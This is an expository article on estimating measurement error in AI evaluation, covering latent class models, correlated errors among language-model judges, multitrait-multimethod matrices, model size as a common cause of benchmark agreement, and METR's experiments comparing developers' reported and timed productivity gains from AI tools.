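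Replacing one of the three measures and repeating the calculation is also a useful check. McColl and colleagues did this using three satellite wind products in turn. The estimated errors of the buoys and the weather model should have stayed the same, but they changed by more than sampling error could explain. The researchers suspected small violations of their assumptions or inaccurate corrections for the difference in area.

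The straight-line assumption can also fail when the best models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, because further gains in ability then barely raise the score. The errors then depend on the target, since the benchmark understates the ability of the strongest models most. A sample with many such models needs a harder benchmark or a curve instead of a line.

### A test for a single common factor

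Sometimes the analyst has only three correlations and wants to know whether one underlying quantity could explain them. Let a, b and c be the correlations of X, Y and Z with that quantity, known as their *loadings*. If the errors are independent, then r(X, Y) = ab, r(Y, Z) = bc and r(X, Z) = ac. Multiplying the first two gives

r(X, Y)·r(Y, Z) = b²·ac = b²·r(X, Z)

No correlation exceeds 1, so b² is at most 1. If the loadings are also non-negative, it follows that

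r(X, Z) ≥ r(X, Y)·r(Y, Z)

The same argument gives two more inequalities, with X or Z as the measure in the middle. Random error lowers the loadings but cannot make the inequalities fail, so the correlations don't need to be corrected for attenuation first. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) applied this test to AI models' questionnaire answers.

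Suppose that a general productivity poll correlates at 0.7 with both measured speed gains and measured value gains. If all three reflect one quantity, speed and value must correlate at 0.49 or more. If they correlated at only 0.2, b², the share of the poll's variance that comes from the common quantity, would be 2.45. This is impossible because a share above 1 would make the poll's error variance negative.

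A violation therefore shows that one common factor with independent errors is not enough, but not what else is needed. The poll might share a bias with one of the other measures, or speed and value might be different things and the poll might measure a mixture of both. In a small sample, the violation could also be due to chance. With 25 people, a correlation of 0.2 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.21 to 0.55, which includes the required 0.49.

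Passing the test is weak evidence that the reliability estimates are correct. If the shared covariance in the earlier example with staff and users is reduced from 0.5 to 0.3, all three inequalities hold, but the formulas give the benchmark a reliability of 0.62, the lowest of the three, when its true reliability of 0.80 is the highest. Measures that all share the same bias can also pass easily, because the target plus the bias acts as a single factor.

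### Yes/no measures and a false reference standard

Many questions about AI have yes/no answers, such as whether a model can complete a given task. The straight-line model fits these poorly because the error depends on the truth. If the right answer is yes, the only possible error is a no. Each measure therefore needs two accuracy rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of tasks the model can do that the measure marks as yes, and *specificity* is the share of tasks the model cannot do that the measure marks as no.

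Suppose staff judge whether a model can do each task, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. An automated test has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.95, so it often fails correct work but rarely passes bad work. The company applies both to 1,000 fairly easy tasks, of which the model can do 80%, and 1,000 hard ones, of which it can do 20%. These shares are the *base rates*. If the two measures make independent errors, the expected results are:

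| Staff | Test | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Pass | 507 | 138 |
| Yes | Fail | 273 | 282 |
| No | Pass | 63 | 42 |
| No | Fail | 157 | 538 |

Now suppose the company uses the automated test as its reference standard. In the easy set, the test fails the model on 430 tasks and staff said no to 157 of them, so their specificity appears to be 0.37. In the hard set, they said no to 538 of 820, so it appears to be 0.66. The true figure is 0.70 in both sets. Of the 273 apparent false positives in the easy set, 216 are tasks that the model could do but the test wrongly failed. The company would conclude that its staff are far too optimistic and that they judge hard tasks much better than easy ones.

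*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) explains that if the standard misses true positives, it inflates the other measure's false positive rate, and if it produces false positives, it inflates the other measure's false negative rate. Hui and Walter mention computer diagnosis, which looks worse than it is when researchers treat a physician's diagnosis as correct. Walter and Irwig note that it is tempting to assume a senior clinician is always accurate, "at least relative to junior students".

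Choosing the tasks carefully can limit the damage. Hui and Walter cite Greenberg and Jekel's suggestion to estimate false positives where almost nobody has the disease and false negatives where almost everybody does. In the AI example, suppose the company checks its staff on a set of tasks where the model can do only 2%. There are few correct solutions for the test to wrongly reject, so the staff's apparent specificity is 0.696, very close to the truth. This method requires knowing roughly which tasks are far beyond the model, and it assumes that staff judge those tasks as accurately as others.

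### Two measures and two populations

Hui and Walter showed how to estimate the accuracy of both measures without a reference standard. Cross-tabulating the two measures' results on one set of tasks gives four counts, only three of which are free because the four add up to the total. There are five unknowns: the base rate, two sensitivities and two specificities. A second set adds three free counts and only one unknown, its base rate, provided that each measure is equally accurate in both sets. Together, the two sets give six free counts and six unknowns.

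The solution for the AI example takes a few steps. For each measure, let J be sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This is how much more often the measure says yes to a task the model can do than to one it cannot. A measure's share of yes answers is then

P(yes) = (1 − specificity) + base rate × J

Staff say yes to 78% of the easy tasks and 42% of the hard ones. The difference, 0.36, equals the staff's J times D, where D is the difference between the base rates. The test passes 57% of the easy tasks and 18% of the hard ones, so the test's J times D is 0.39.

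The agreement between the two measures within each set provides the remaining information. If their errors are independent, the covariance of their answers is

base rate × (1 − base rate) × J_staff × J_test

In the easy set the covariance is 0.507 − 0.78 × 0.57 = 0.0624. It happens to be the same in the hard set, where it is 0.138 − 0.42 × 0.18. Because the base rates differ, this is possible only if they add up to 1, so they are (1 + D)/2 and (1 − D)/2. Dividing the covariance by 0.36 × 0.39 removes both values of J and leaves

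(1 − D²)/4 = 0.444·D²

so D is 0.6 and the base rates are 0.8 and 0.2. J is 0.36/0.6 = 0.6 for the staff and 0.39/0.6 = 0.65 for the test. The staff's false positive rate is 0.78 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.30, which gives a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9. The same steps recover 0.95 and 0.7 for the test.

The equation also allows D = −0.6, a mirror solution that swaps the meanings of yes and no. In this solution, the model does only 20% of the easy tasks, and staff judge them with a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.1. Hui and Walter rule it out by requiring at least one measure to be better than guessing. That requirement has to come from prior knowledge because it can't be derived from the cells.

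Hui and Walter's example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. They combined data on 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a study at a sanatorium, and estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second were infected. They estimated false negative rates of 3.4% for the Mantoux test and 3.1% for the Tine test. A separate study of 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by culture found rates of 3.0% and 3.3%. This agreement is reassuring, although Hui and Walter recommend assuming independent errors for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, and two skin tests don't fit that description well.

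With three measures, each one's error can be estimated from a single population, since there are then seven free cells and seven unknowns. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) contains an exact solution for three AI classifiers with independent errors. Models of this kind are called *latent class models* because they sort cases into classes that nobody observes directly, here "can do" and "cannot do".

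### How the assumptions fail for AI

Staff and an automated test may both wrongly pass the same work, such as a program that runs cleanly but ignores part of the request. If their errors were independent, both would pass the model on 1.5% of the tasks it cannot do. If the figure is instead 4%, with each measure's accuracy unchanged, the Hui and Walter solution overstates the accuracy of both measures. It puts the staff's specificity at 0.74 instead of 0.70 and the test's at 0.99 instead of 0.95. It also overstates the model's capability, putting the base rate of the hard set at 0.25 instead of 0.20.

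Equal accuracy in both sets is just as doubtful. Staff who know that a set is hard may be quicker to answer no. If their specificity is 0.8 in the hard set and 0.7 in the easy one, the method estimates it at 0.81, higher than either. The estimate of the test's sensitivity also falls from 0.70 to 0.68, although the test has not changed. The risk is greatest when the two sets come from different fields or different years. Splitting one collection at random would make equal accuracy more plausible, but the base rates would then be nearly equal, and the method needs them to differ.

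With base rates of 0.55 and 0.45, staff would say yes to 63% and 57% of the tasks. Every later step depends on this difference of 6 percentage points, which has a standard error of about 2.2 points with 1,000 tasks in each set. In the original example, the difference was 36 points, with a standard error of 2.0.

There may not be two distinct classes, "can do the task" and "cannot do the task", because a model may succeed in only some of its attempts, such as six out of ten. The company has to choose a threshold, such as success in at least half of all attempts, and both measures have to use it. Otherwise staff may be judging whether the model could ever succeed while the test records whether it succeeded on a single attempt.

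Analysts can allow for shared errors by adding covariance terms, but each term adds an unknown to estimate. One term for tasks the model can do and another for tasks it cannot would bring the unknowns to eight, with only six free cells. A third measure would raise the free cells to 14 and the basic unknowns to eight, which leaves room for some covariances. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025) compares two such models used in medicine. The multivariate probit gives each pair of tests its own correlation, while the latent trait model has fewer parameters and restricts the pattern of correlations.

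Bayesian priors are another option. A company that has audited a sample of its automated test's failures will have some idea of the test's sensitivity and can give the statistical model a range of plausible values. The data can correct a poor prior if the quantity is identifiable. If it is not, the prior will still influence the answer however many tasks the company adds, so the company should repeat the analysis with different priors and report how much the answer changes.

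### Latent class models for language-model judges

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models because the models now grade so much work. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested the common shortcut of asking one model the same question several times and treating the replies as separate measures. Seven open-weight models judged whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer, ten times for each item. With three prompts and two sets of questions, there were 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set. The researchers used human labels only to check the results.

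The standard latent class model assumes that the ten replies have independent errors. It underestimated the sum of the judge's two error rates in all 42 combinations, by a median of 0.31. The model's 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the value from the human labels. The model underestimates error because a judge that misunderstands an item tends to give the same wrong reply every time. Many items therefore get ten yeses or ten noes, which the model counts as evidence of accuracy.

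Zhang and Martinez added one parameter for the correlation between replies to the same item. With this parameter, 90% of the intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the human value on the question set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. The intervals were also about twelve times as wide as before, which more accurately reflected how little information the repeated replies had added.

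When the correlation must also be estimated, having at least as many free frequencies as unknowns is necessary but doesn't guarantee a single answer. With four replies per item, the number of yeses ranges from zero to four, and the five frequencies sum to one, so four are free. There are also four unknowns: the base rate, two error rates and the correlation. Zhang and Martinez proved that two different sets of these values can produce the same frequencies. Five replies per item are enough to give a single answer for almost all values.

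Even five or more replies work poorly when the correlation is very high. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9 and ten replies, the improved model still underestimated a total error rate of 0.25 by 0.19. At a correlation of 1, all replies to an item are identical, so the error rates are not identifiable.

Asking different models is better than asking one model repeatedly, but their errors are not independent either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify sentence pairs. Their majority vote was less accurate than it would have been if their errors were independent. Kohli tried to correct for this with several methods, including Dawid and Skene's 1979 latent class model for estimating doctors' error rates without knowing the true diagnoses. None recovered more than 11% of the lost accuracy, even with access to the correct answers.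 *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence between judges instead of assuming they are independent.

A small set of trusted labels makes many of these problems easier. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used one to measure how strongly judges' errors correlate instead of assuming a value. For judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the average correlation was 0.56 on one set of 400 comparisons. Between a leading commercial model and a small open-weight one, it was 0.07. A developer looking for a third measure might therefore do better with a weaker judge of a different kind than with another top model, as long as the weaker judge is clearly better than guessing.

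Trusted labels can also correct a judge's overall result. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which solves the earlier equation for the base rate:

base rate = (P(yes) + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The automated test in the example passed the model on 57% of the easy tasks. If labelled tasks show that its sensitivity is 0.7 and its specificity 0.95, the corrected figure is 0.52/0.65, or 80%. An error in specificity distorts the correction more when few tasks are truly positive. If the company wrongly put the specificity at 0.90, it would estimate 78% instead of 80% for the easy set, but 13% instead of 20% for the hard set.

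Zhang and Martinez found that, for judges that could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, labelling 5% of the items (five to seven) reduced the average error in the estimated base rate from 0.286 to 0.030. They had chosen these items to match the true proportions, so a random sample would do less well. The labels did not help to classify the remaining items individually.

Limits can be set on the errors even without labels. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) examines which accuracies are possible given only how often the experts agreed and disagreed. In the easy set, staff and the automated test gave different answers on 336 of 1,000 tasks. One of them must be wrong each time, so together they made at least 336 errors, and one of them made at least 168. This holds whether or not their errors are independent. The actual total was 390, because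 on 27 tasks both were wrong and gave the same answer. If they had agreed on every task, the lower limit would have been zero, but both could still have been wrong every time.

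## When agreement is evidence and when it is shared bias

Two measures that agree can both be wrong, so their agreement is good evidence only if they would rarely be wrong in the same way. If a programmer's estimate and a timer both indicate a large speed gain, the simplest explanation is that the gain is real, because their errors have no common cause.

William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, developed this argument in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). He called a result *robust* if several independent ways of detecting, measuring or deriving it give the same answer.

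Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how physicists judged thermometers by their agreement when they had no reference standard. To check whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, they needed to know the true temperature, and for that they needed a thermometer they already trusted. In the 1840s, Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with each other. An object has only one temperature at a time, so if two thermometers disagree, at least one is wrong. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when the air inside them had different densities, so Regnault preferred them.

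His test could expose a bad type of thermometer, but it could not prove that a good one was accurate, because any error caused by air itself would have affected every air thermometer. Air does cause a small error of this kind, because it is not a perfect gas.

The main objection to the argument from agreement is that independence is also an assumption and needs its own evidence. Wimsatt gave an example from biology, where many mathematical models had all given the result that natural selection between groups is too weak to matter. These results looked separate, but a review by Michael Wade showed that the models shared simplifying assumptions unfavourable to group selection. Their agreement came largely from those assumptions.

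### How much a second yes is worth

Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some capability. It has two measures, and each gives a yes with probability 0.8 if the capability is present and 0.3 if it is not. After one yes, the probability that the model has the capability is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 73%

If the measures are independent, the probability of two yeses is 0.8² = 0.64 with the capability and 0.3² = 0.09 without it. Two yeses raise the company's estimate to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.09), or 88%. If the second measure copies the first, its yes adds no information and the estimate stays at 73%.

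Suppose the second measure copies the first half the time and is otherwise independent. When the first measure gives a yes, the second also does with probability 0.9 if the capability is present and 0.65 if it is not. After two yeses, the estimate is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.195), or 79%. The estimate is also 79% if the company thinks the second measure is equally likely to be a complete copy or fully independent, so doubt about independence lowers the value of agreement just as partial copying does.

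Adding more measures does not necessarily help. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a shared fault that makes every measure give a yes regardless of the truth. For example, the answers to all the tests may have leaked into the model's training data. If every measure gives a yes, the probabilities are:

| Number of measures | All independent | 10% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 69% |
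| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 82% |
| 5 | 99% | 79% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 66% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 52% |

When the measures might share a fault, the estimated probability that the model has the capability peaks at three agreeing measures and falls as more agree. If the model has the capability and ten independent measures each miss it 20% of the time, all ten would detect it only 11% of the time. Unanimous agreement among that many imperfect measures is therefore a sign that something is wrong with them.

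The company can look for evidence that the two measures are independent by running both on tasks the model certainly cannot do. Both should give a yes on 9% of these tasks if the measures are independent, 19.5% if one copies the other's result half the time, and 30% if it always does.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Another way to look for shared bias is to measure something else with the same methods. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed this for psychological tests. Measures of the same trait should correlate strongly (*convergent validity*), and more strongly than measures of different traits (*discriminant validity*). Kearns gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks. If their scores correlate no more with each other than with scores on a geography quiz, there is little reason to think they measure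 mathematical ability in particular.

Suppose a company measures coding ability and medical knowledge in a large number of models, using staff ratings and graded tests for each. It calculates these correlations across the models:

| | Coding, ratings | Medicine, ratings | Coding, tests | Medicine, tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, ratings | (0.85) | | | |
| Medicine, ratings | 0.34 | (0.85) | | |
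| Coding, tests | 0.60 | 0.24 | (0.90) | |
| Medicine, tests | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.39 | (0.90) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix*, a glossary entry, notes that the diagonal holds reliability estimates because a measure's correlation with itself would always be 1. The other blocks have long names that say whether the trait and the method are the same (*mono-*) or different (*hetero-*):

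- Monotrait-heteromethod: the same trait measured in different ways, here 0.60 for both coding and medicine. These two values form the *validity diagonal*.
- Heterotrait-monomethod: different traits measured in the same way, here 0.34 for ratings and 0.39 for tests.
- Heterotrait-heteromethod: different traits measured in different ways, here 0.24 in both cells.

Campbell and Fiske's criteria are that each value on the validity diagonal should be

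1. significantly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing;
2. higher than the correlations between different traits measured in different ways;
3. higher than the correlations between different traits measured in the same way.

They also wanted the traits to be related in the same pattern in every block, but checking this requires at least three traits. The company's matrix meets all three numbered criteria.

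Now suppose another company obtains this matrix:

| | Coding, ratings | Medicine, ratings | Coding, tests | Medicine, tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, ratings | (0.90) | | | |
| Medicine, ratings | 0.85 | (0.90) | | |
| Coding, tests | 0.70 | 0.70 | (0.90) | |
| Medicine, tests | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | (0.90) |

Staff ratings of coding ability now correlate with coding tests at 0.70, so they would look more accurate than before to a company that checked only coding. But the coding ratings correlate just as strongly with the medical tests, and even more strongly with the medical ratings, so the matrix fails the second and third criteria. The staff may know which models are good in general, but there is no evidence that they can judge coding in particular.

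### Common-method variance

*Common-method variance* is variation in scores that comes from how something is measured. Some models write so fluently that staff rate them highly on everything, and others lose marks on every test because they ignore the required answer format. Either effect makes different traits look more alike than they are.

A simple model shows how the matrix separates this from the traits. Let each standardised score be

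x = a·T + m·M + e

where T is the trait, M is the effect of the method and e is everything else. If ρ is the correlation between the two traits, and the method effects are unrelated to the traits and to each other, the expected correlations are:

| Traits | Methods | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | a² |
| Different | Different | a²ρ |
| Different | Same | a²ρ + m² |

In the matrix that passed, a² is 0.60 and a²ρ is 0.24, so ρ, the correlation between coding and medicine, is 0.4. The method accounts for 10% of the variance in ratings (0.34 − 0.24) and 15% of the variance in test scores. In the matrix that failed, a²ρ equals a², so ρ is 1 and the data contain only one trait.

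That one trait could be a real general ability or a bias that ratings and tests share. The equations include the assumption that the two method effects are unrelated, which rules out a shared bias.

The matrix can also fail to reveal copying. Suppose staff look up each model's published coding and medical scores before they rate it. Their ratings in each field will follow the test scores in that field, so the matrix will look excellent even though the staff have added no information. To rule this out, the company has to know how the staff formed their opinions.

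Random error can produce the opposite mistake. If coding and medical ability truly correlate at 0.7, tests of the two with reliabilities of 0.9 will correlate at 0.63. Staff ratings of coding ability whose only flaw is random error, but whose reliability is 0.4, will correlate with the coding test at √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.60. Because 0.60 is below 0.63, the ratings fail the third criterion through noise alone, even if neither method is biased. Marsh and colleagues proposed an extended version of the framework based on latent correlations, which are estimated correlations between the underlying traits.

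### Personality in language models

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), by Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, was an early application of these ideas to language models. They gave Google's PaLM models two standard personality questionnaires and compared the results. The evidence of validity was stronger for larger models and for models trained to follow instructions. But each model completed both questionnaires, so a general habit in how it answers questionnaires could have contributed to their agreement.

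*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used methods that differ more. It measured six personality traits, such as assertiveness and respectfulness, in simulated users, which are language models instructed to act as a particular person so that developers can test AI assistants on them. Each simulated user was measured in three ways: it completed an 18-item questionnaire five times, chose between possible actions in 30 everyday situations, and answered 18 open questions in writing. A fixed key scored the choices, and another language model graded the written answers.

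The main dataset had 75 well-known people and fictional characters. Four models played each of them from five kinds of description, ranging from raw dialogue to an explicit list of traits. With six traits and three pairs of methods, this gave 360 tests of each criterion:

| Criterion | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| Same-trait correlation is significantly above zero | 99% |
| It exceeds correlations between different traits across methods | 79% |
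| It exceeds correlations between different traits within a method | 71% |
| All three | 68% |

The 99% is not very informative because, with 75 personas, a correlation of about 0.23 is significant, and a bias shared by all three methods could easily produce one that large. The other two criteria are harder to meet, and the results varied greatly by trait. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, but creative imagination met the third criterion in only 18% of its tests. On two datasets of personas derived from ordinary users' conversations with chatbots, 75% and 63% of tests met all three criteria.

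Zhang and colleagues also checked whether they could identify a persona from its behaviour. They compared each persona's choices with all 75 questionnaire profiles, and the best match was the persona's own profile in 15% of cases. With written answers, the rate was 10%, and guessing would give 1.3%. A general response style therefore cannot explain all of the agreement, although most personas best matched another persona's profile.

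The remaining weakness is that the same model answered in all three formats. If it represents a character as more assertive than people generally do, it can repeat that mistake in all three. Users of the Personality Database website had voted on the traits of the 75 well-known personas, which provided an outside measure. The situational choices correlated with the questionnaires at 0.80 on average, but with the votes at only 0.57. The questionnaires correlated with the votes at 0.62.

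Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower correlations with the votes. The votes are noisy and cover broad personality domains rather than the six specific traits, which lowers their correlations with everything else. The questionnaires and choices come from the same model, which raises the correlation between them. The researchers could not separate these effects.

The formula for three measures estimates how much of each measure's variance comes from the traits, assuming the measures have independent errors and so no shared bias. A rough calculation from the averages gives 0.57 × 0.62/0.80, or 44%, for the votes and 87% for the questionnaires. But if the questionnaires and choices share a bias, the formula gives too low a figure for the votes and too high a figure for the questionnaires. We would therefore expect a high figure for the model's self-report whether it is accurate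 or consistently mistaken.

In another analysis, the researchers found that personas whose behaviour matched their questionnaire more closely also tended to match the votes more closely. The correlation between these two kinds of agreement was 0.39 when both comparisons used the situational choices and 0.44 when both used the written answers. It fell to 0.31 or 0.32 when one comparison used choices and the other used written answers, so part of the stronger relationship came from using the same behavioural measure twice.

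The internal measure still has a practical use, since it ranked the five kinds of description in the same order as the votes, with two of them nearly tied. A developer may not need an outside reference to learn which description produces the most consistent persona, but does need one to learn whether the persona resembles a real person. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that their method can answer the second question.

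### A geometric version without data

In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose a broader use of the matrix. They represent each of a model's answers as a point in space, for instance by placing political statements on an economic and a social axis. Evaluators then reword the prompt, translate it or assign the model a role, and measure how far the answers move.

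The paper defines nine metrics in this way. For example, its paraphrase instability score is the average distance of the answers to reworded prompts from the centre of those answers. Other metrics measure how far the answers are from a desired answer or how wide a region they cover. The researchers group eight metrics into three traits (instability, position and coverage), and the ninth measures the stability of an AI judge.

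Separating these properties is sensible because a single score would hide cases where a model has the desired position on average but its individual answers vary widely. If a model's answers are stable when evaluators reword a question but not when they translate it, the model probably has a problem with languages rather than a general one.

But Campbell and Fiske's matrix contains correlations, while the one from Sakhawat and colleagues contains the names of metrics. Sakhawat and colleagues report no new measurements, so the criteria cannot be applied. They describe the three traits as orthogonal, meaning unrelated, but do not test this. They even cite another study's correlation of −0.41 between political slant (position) and pluralism (coverage). Slant and pluralism may be different concepts, but if Sakhawat and colleagues call them orthogonal, they should explain why they are correlated.

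The role of instability is also unclear. The paper lists it as one of the three traits but also treats it as variance caused by the method. The paper splits an observed movement into a trait part, a method part and random error, but gives no procedure for estimating them. Its only rule is that large movements under every kind of change indicate a trait, while a large movement under only one kind indicates a method effect.

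Individual metrics have problems too. The linguistic divergence score divides the average distance between the centres of a model's answers in different languages by the paraphrase instability score. According to the paper, a score of about 1 proves that translation causes no more instability than rewording. But averaging answers reduces noise, so the centres should lie closer together than individual answers do. If language has no effect and the answers are normally distributed, the expected score is roughly √(2/(V − 1)) for V paraphrases per language. With nine paraphrases, that is 0.5, so a score of 1 could indicate a real language effect.

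All the distances also depend on the system that converts text into points. If that system handles Bengali badly, a model may appear unstable in Bengali under every metric, which is an example of common-method variance. Sakhawat and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion can distort the results. Comparing at least two unrelated conversion systems would show how serious the distortion is. Sakhawat and colleagues also exclude logic, arithmetic and program code, because changing one character can change the whole meaning. Their framework therefore doesn't apply to many of the capabilities that developers most need to measure.

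### Model size as a common cause

Benchmarks can also agree because their scores depend on the same property of the models. Size, the number of parameters that training adjusts, is an obvious candidate because larger models tend to do better on almost everything.

Kearns measured this effect in 4,395 openly available models, using 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language problems. The average rank correlation between pairs of groups was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve that predicts each group's scores from model size and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and a few pairs had slightly negative correlations.

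The formula for a *partial correlation* gives a sense of how this works:

r(X, Y | S) = (r(X, Y) − r(X, S)·r(Y, S)) / √((1 − r(X, S)²)(1 − r(Y, S)²))

Here S is the logarithm of model size. In Kearns's data, size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task. If size explained 30% of the variance in each of two benchmarks that had nothing else in common, their scores would correlate at 0.30. If they correlated at 0.64 instead, controlling for size would leave a partial correlation of (0.64 − 0.30)/0.70, or 0.49, which is close to what Kearns found.

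Size is therefore an important common cause, but most of the correlation remains after accounting for it. Training data, training methods and a real general ability could all contribute to the rest. The sample may also contain many near-copies, since people often publish several variants of one model. Kearns notes that Ilić and Gignac, who studied the same leaderboard earlier, cut 3,862 models to 591 to remove redundant ones. Kearns dropped only models with incomplete results.

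Ordinary factor analysis explains the scores by a few unobserved capabilities plus error specific to each benchmark. Kearns adds size as an influence on the capabilities. For a single capability, the model is

score = loading × capability + error

capability = w × log(size) + remainder

The loading measures how strongly a benchmark depends on the capability, and w measures how quickly the capability grows with size. The remainder allows two models of the same size to differ in ability. Kearns also transforms each score to log[(score − c)/(1 − score)], where c is the score from guessing, because performance rises along an S-shaped curve as models grow.

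Without these changes, one factor accounted for 72% of the benchmarks' shared variance. Kearns considers it a proxy for size and criticises Ilić and Gignac for interpreting a similar factor as an "Artificial General Ability". With both changes, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%, and they loaded on different kinds of task, such as simple counting, sarcasm and keeping track of several steps.

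The apparent separation of size from capability seems to come mostly from the transformation. With transformed scores and no size term, the factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as in the full model. Size also explained only 47% of the variation in the original dominant factor, so calling that factor "a proxy for size" explains at best half of it.

The size term improved the two measures of fit that penalise complexity, but the other measures became slightly worse. Kearns also used the full model to predict scores on task groups he had left out. It had a lower average error than a method based on principal components (1.16 compared with 1.47) and did better on 12 of the 19 groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results support including size in such models but do not establish that the three factors are distinct capabilities.

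Unlike a shared bias, a common cause doesn't make the scores wrong. If larger models are better at both coding and medicine, tests of the two can correlate and both be accurate. But it would be a mistake to treat that correlation as evidence that the tests measure the same specific ability.

For instance, staff ratings and coding tests correlated at 0.70 in the matrix that failed. If both correlate at 0.8 with the logarithm of model size, their partial correlation controlling for size is only (0.70 − 0.64)/0.36, or 0.17. The ratings would help a company choose between a small model and a large one, but would be very little help in telling which of two equally large models is better at coding. When developers don't publish the size of their models, the company can still compare models released around the same time and at similar prices, although release date and price are rough substitutes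 for size.

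## When the measures disagree: reported and timed gains from AI tools

Two measures can disagree because one is wrong or because they cover different work, people or months. Programmers' productivity with AI is the best-documented example. METR timed programmers in an experiment in early 2025, ran a second experiment with newer tools later that year, and surveyed technical workers in 2026. People reported much larger gains than METR measured.

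### The early-2025 experiment

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour to do their usual work, and each task went through the same steps:

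1. The developer described a real task, such as a bug to fix, that would take at most about two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and submitted it for review.
5. The developer reported the time spent before and after the review.

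The experiment covered 246 tasks, with AI allowed on 136 and not allowed on 110. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, so the experiment measured the effect of having access to AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers defined each task before a coin flip decided whether AI was allowed, so they could not make AI look better by splitting the AI-allowed work into more tasks.

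Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed that it had reduced it by 20%. Outside experts predicted even larger reductions, averaging 39% among 34 economists and 38% among 54 machine-learning specialists.

The 19% increase in time is a corrected figure. Dividing the average time with AI by the average time without it gives a 34% increase, but the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI happened to be slightly harder. Becker and colleagues adjusted for this using the developers' forecasts of how long each task would take without AI. These self-reports made the direct measure more accurate, even though the same developers were wrong about the effect of AI.

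Forecast and actual times correlated at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest, but a constant exaggeration of AI's effect would not change these correlations. They believed that tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, but the measured ratio was 1.19, so they had overestimated their relative speed with AI by a factor of 1.49.

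### Could the timings be wrong?

Developers also reported the task times themselves, but this only required them to keep track of time, not to imagine the same task without AI. The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and excluded from that analysis any task whose reported time differed from the recording by more than 20%. Other measures of the outcome gave a similar slowdown.

In the recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output, and were idle slightly more often.

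Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other ten. Four of the five likely causes concern the setting and the tools: the developers knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, much of the necessary knowledge was undocumented, and the AI was unreliable, with developers accepting fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The result is therefore weak evidence about small new projects or better models.

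The fifth likely cause is overoptimism. Nobody had to use AI, so developers who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped. Their mistaken belief that it saved time may therefore have contributed to the slowdown, as well as making their reports wrong.

Willison, a programmer and blogger, suspected that the developers were still learning to use the tools. More than half had never used Cursor, and the one developer with over 50 hours of experience became faster. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied that earlier studies had found speedups among people with similar or less experience. He added that heavy AI users might become worse at programming without AI, which would increase the measured gain even if AI helped them no more than before.

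The researchers saw no clear improvement over the developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, but Rush accepts that some skills may take hundreds of hours to learn. A long learning curve could explain why the work was slow, but not why the developers thought they had saved time.

### The second experiment

In August 2025, METR (2026) started a new experiment with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects.

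| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of them, second experiment | −18% | −38% to +9% |
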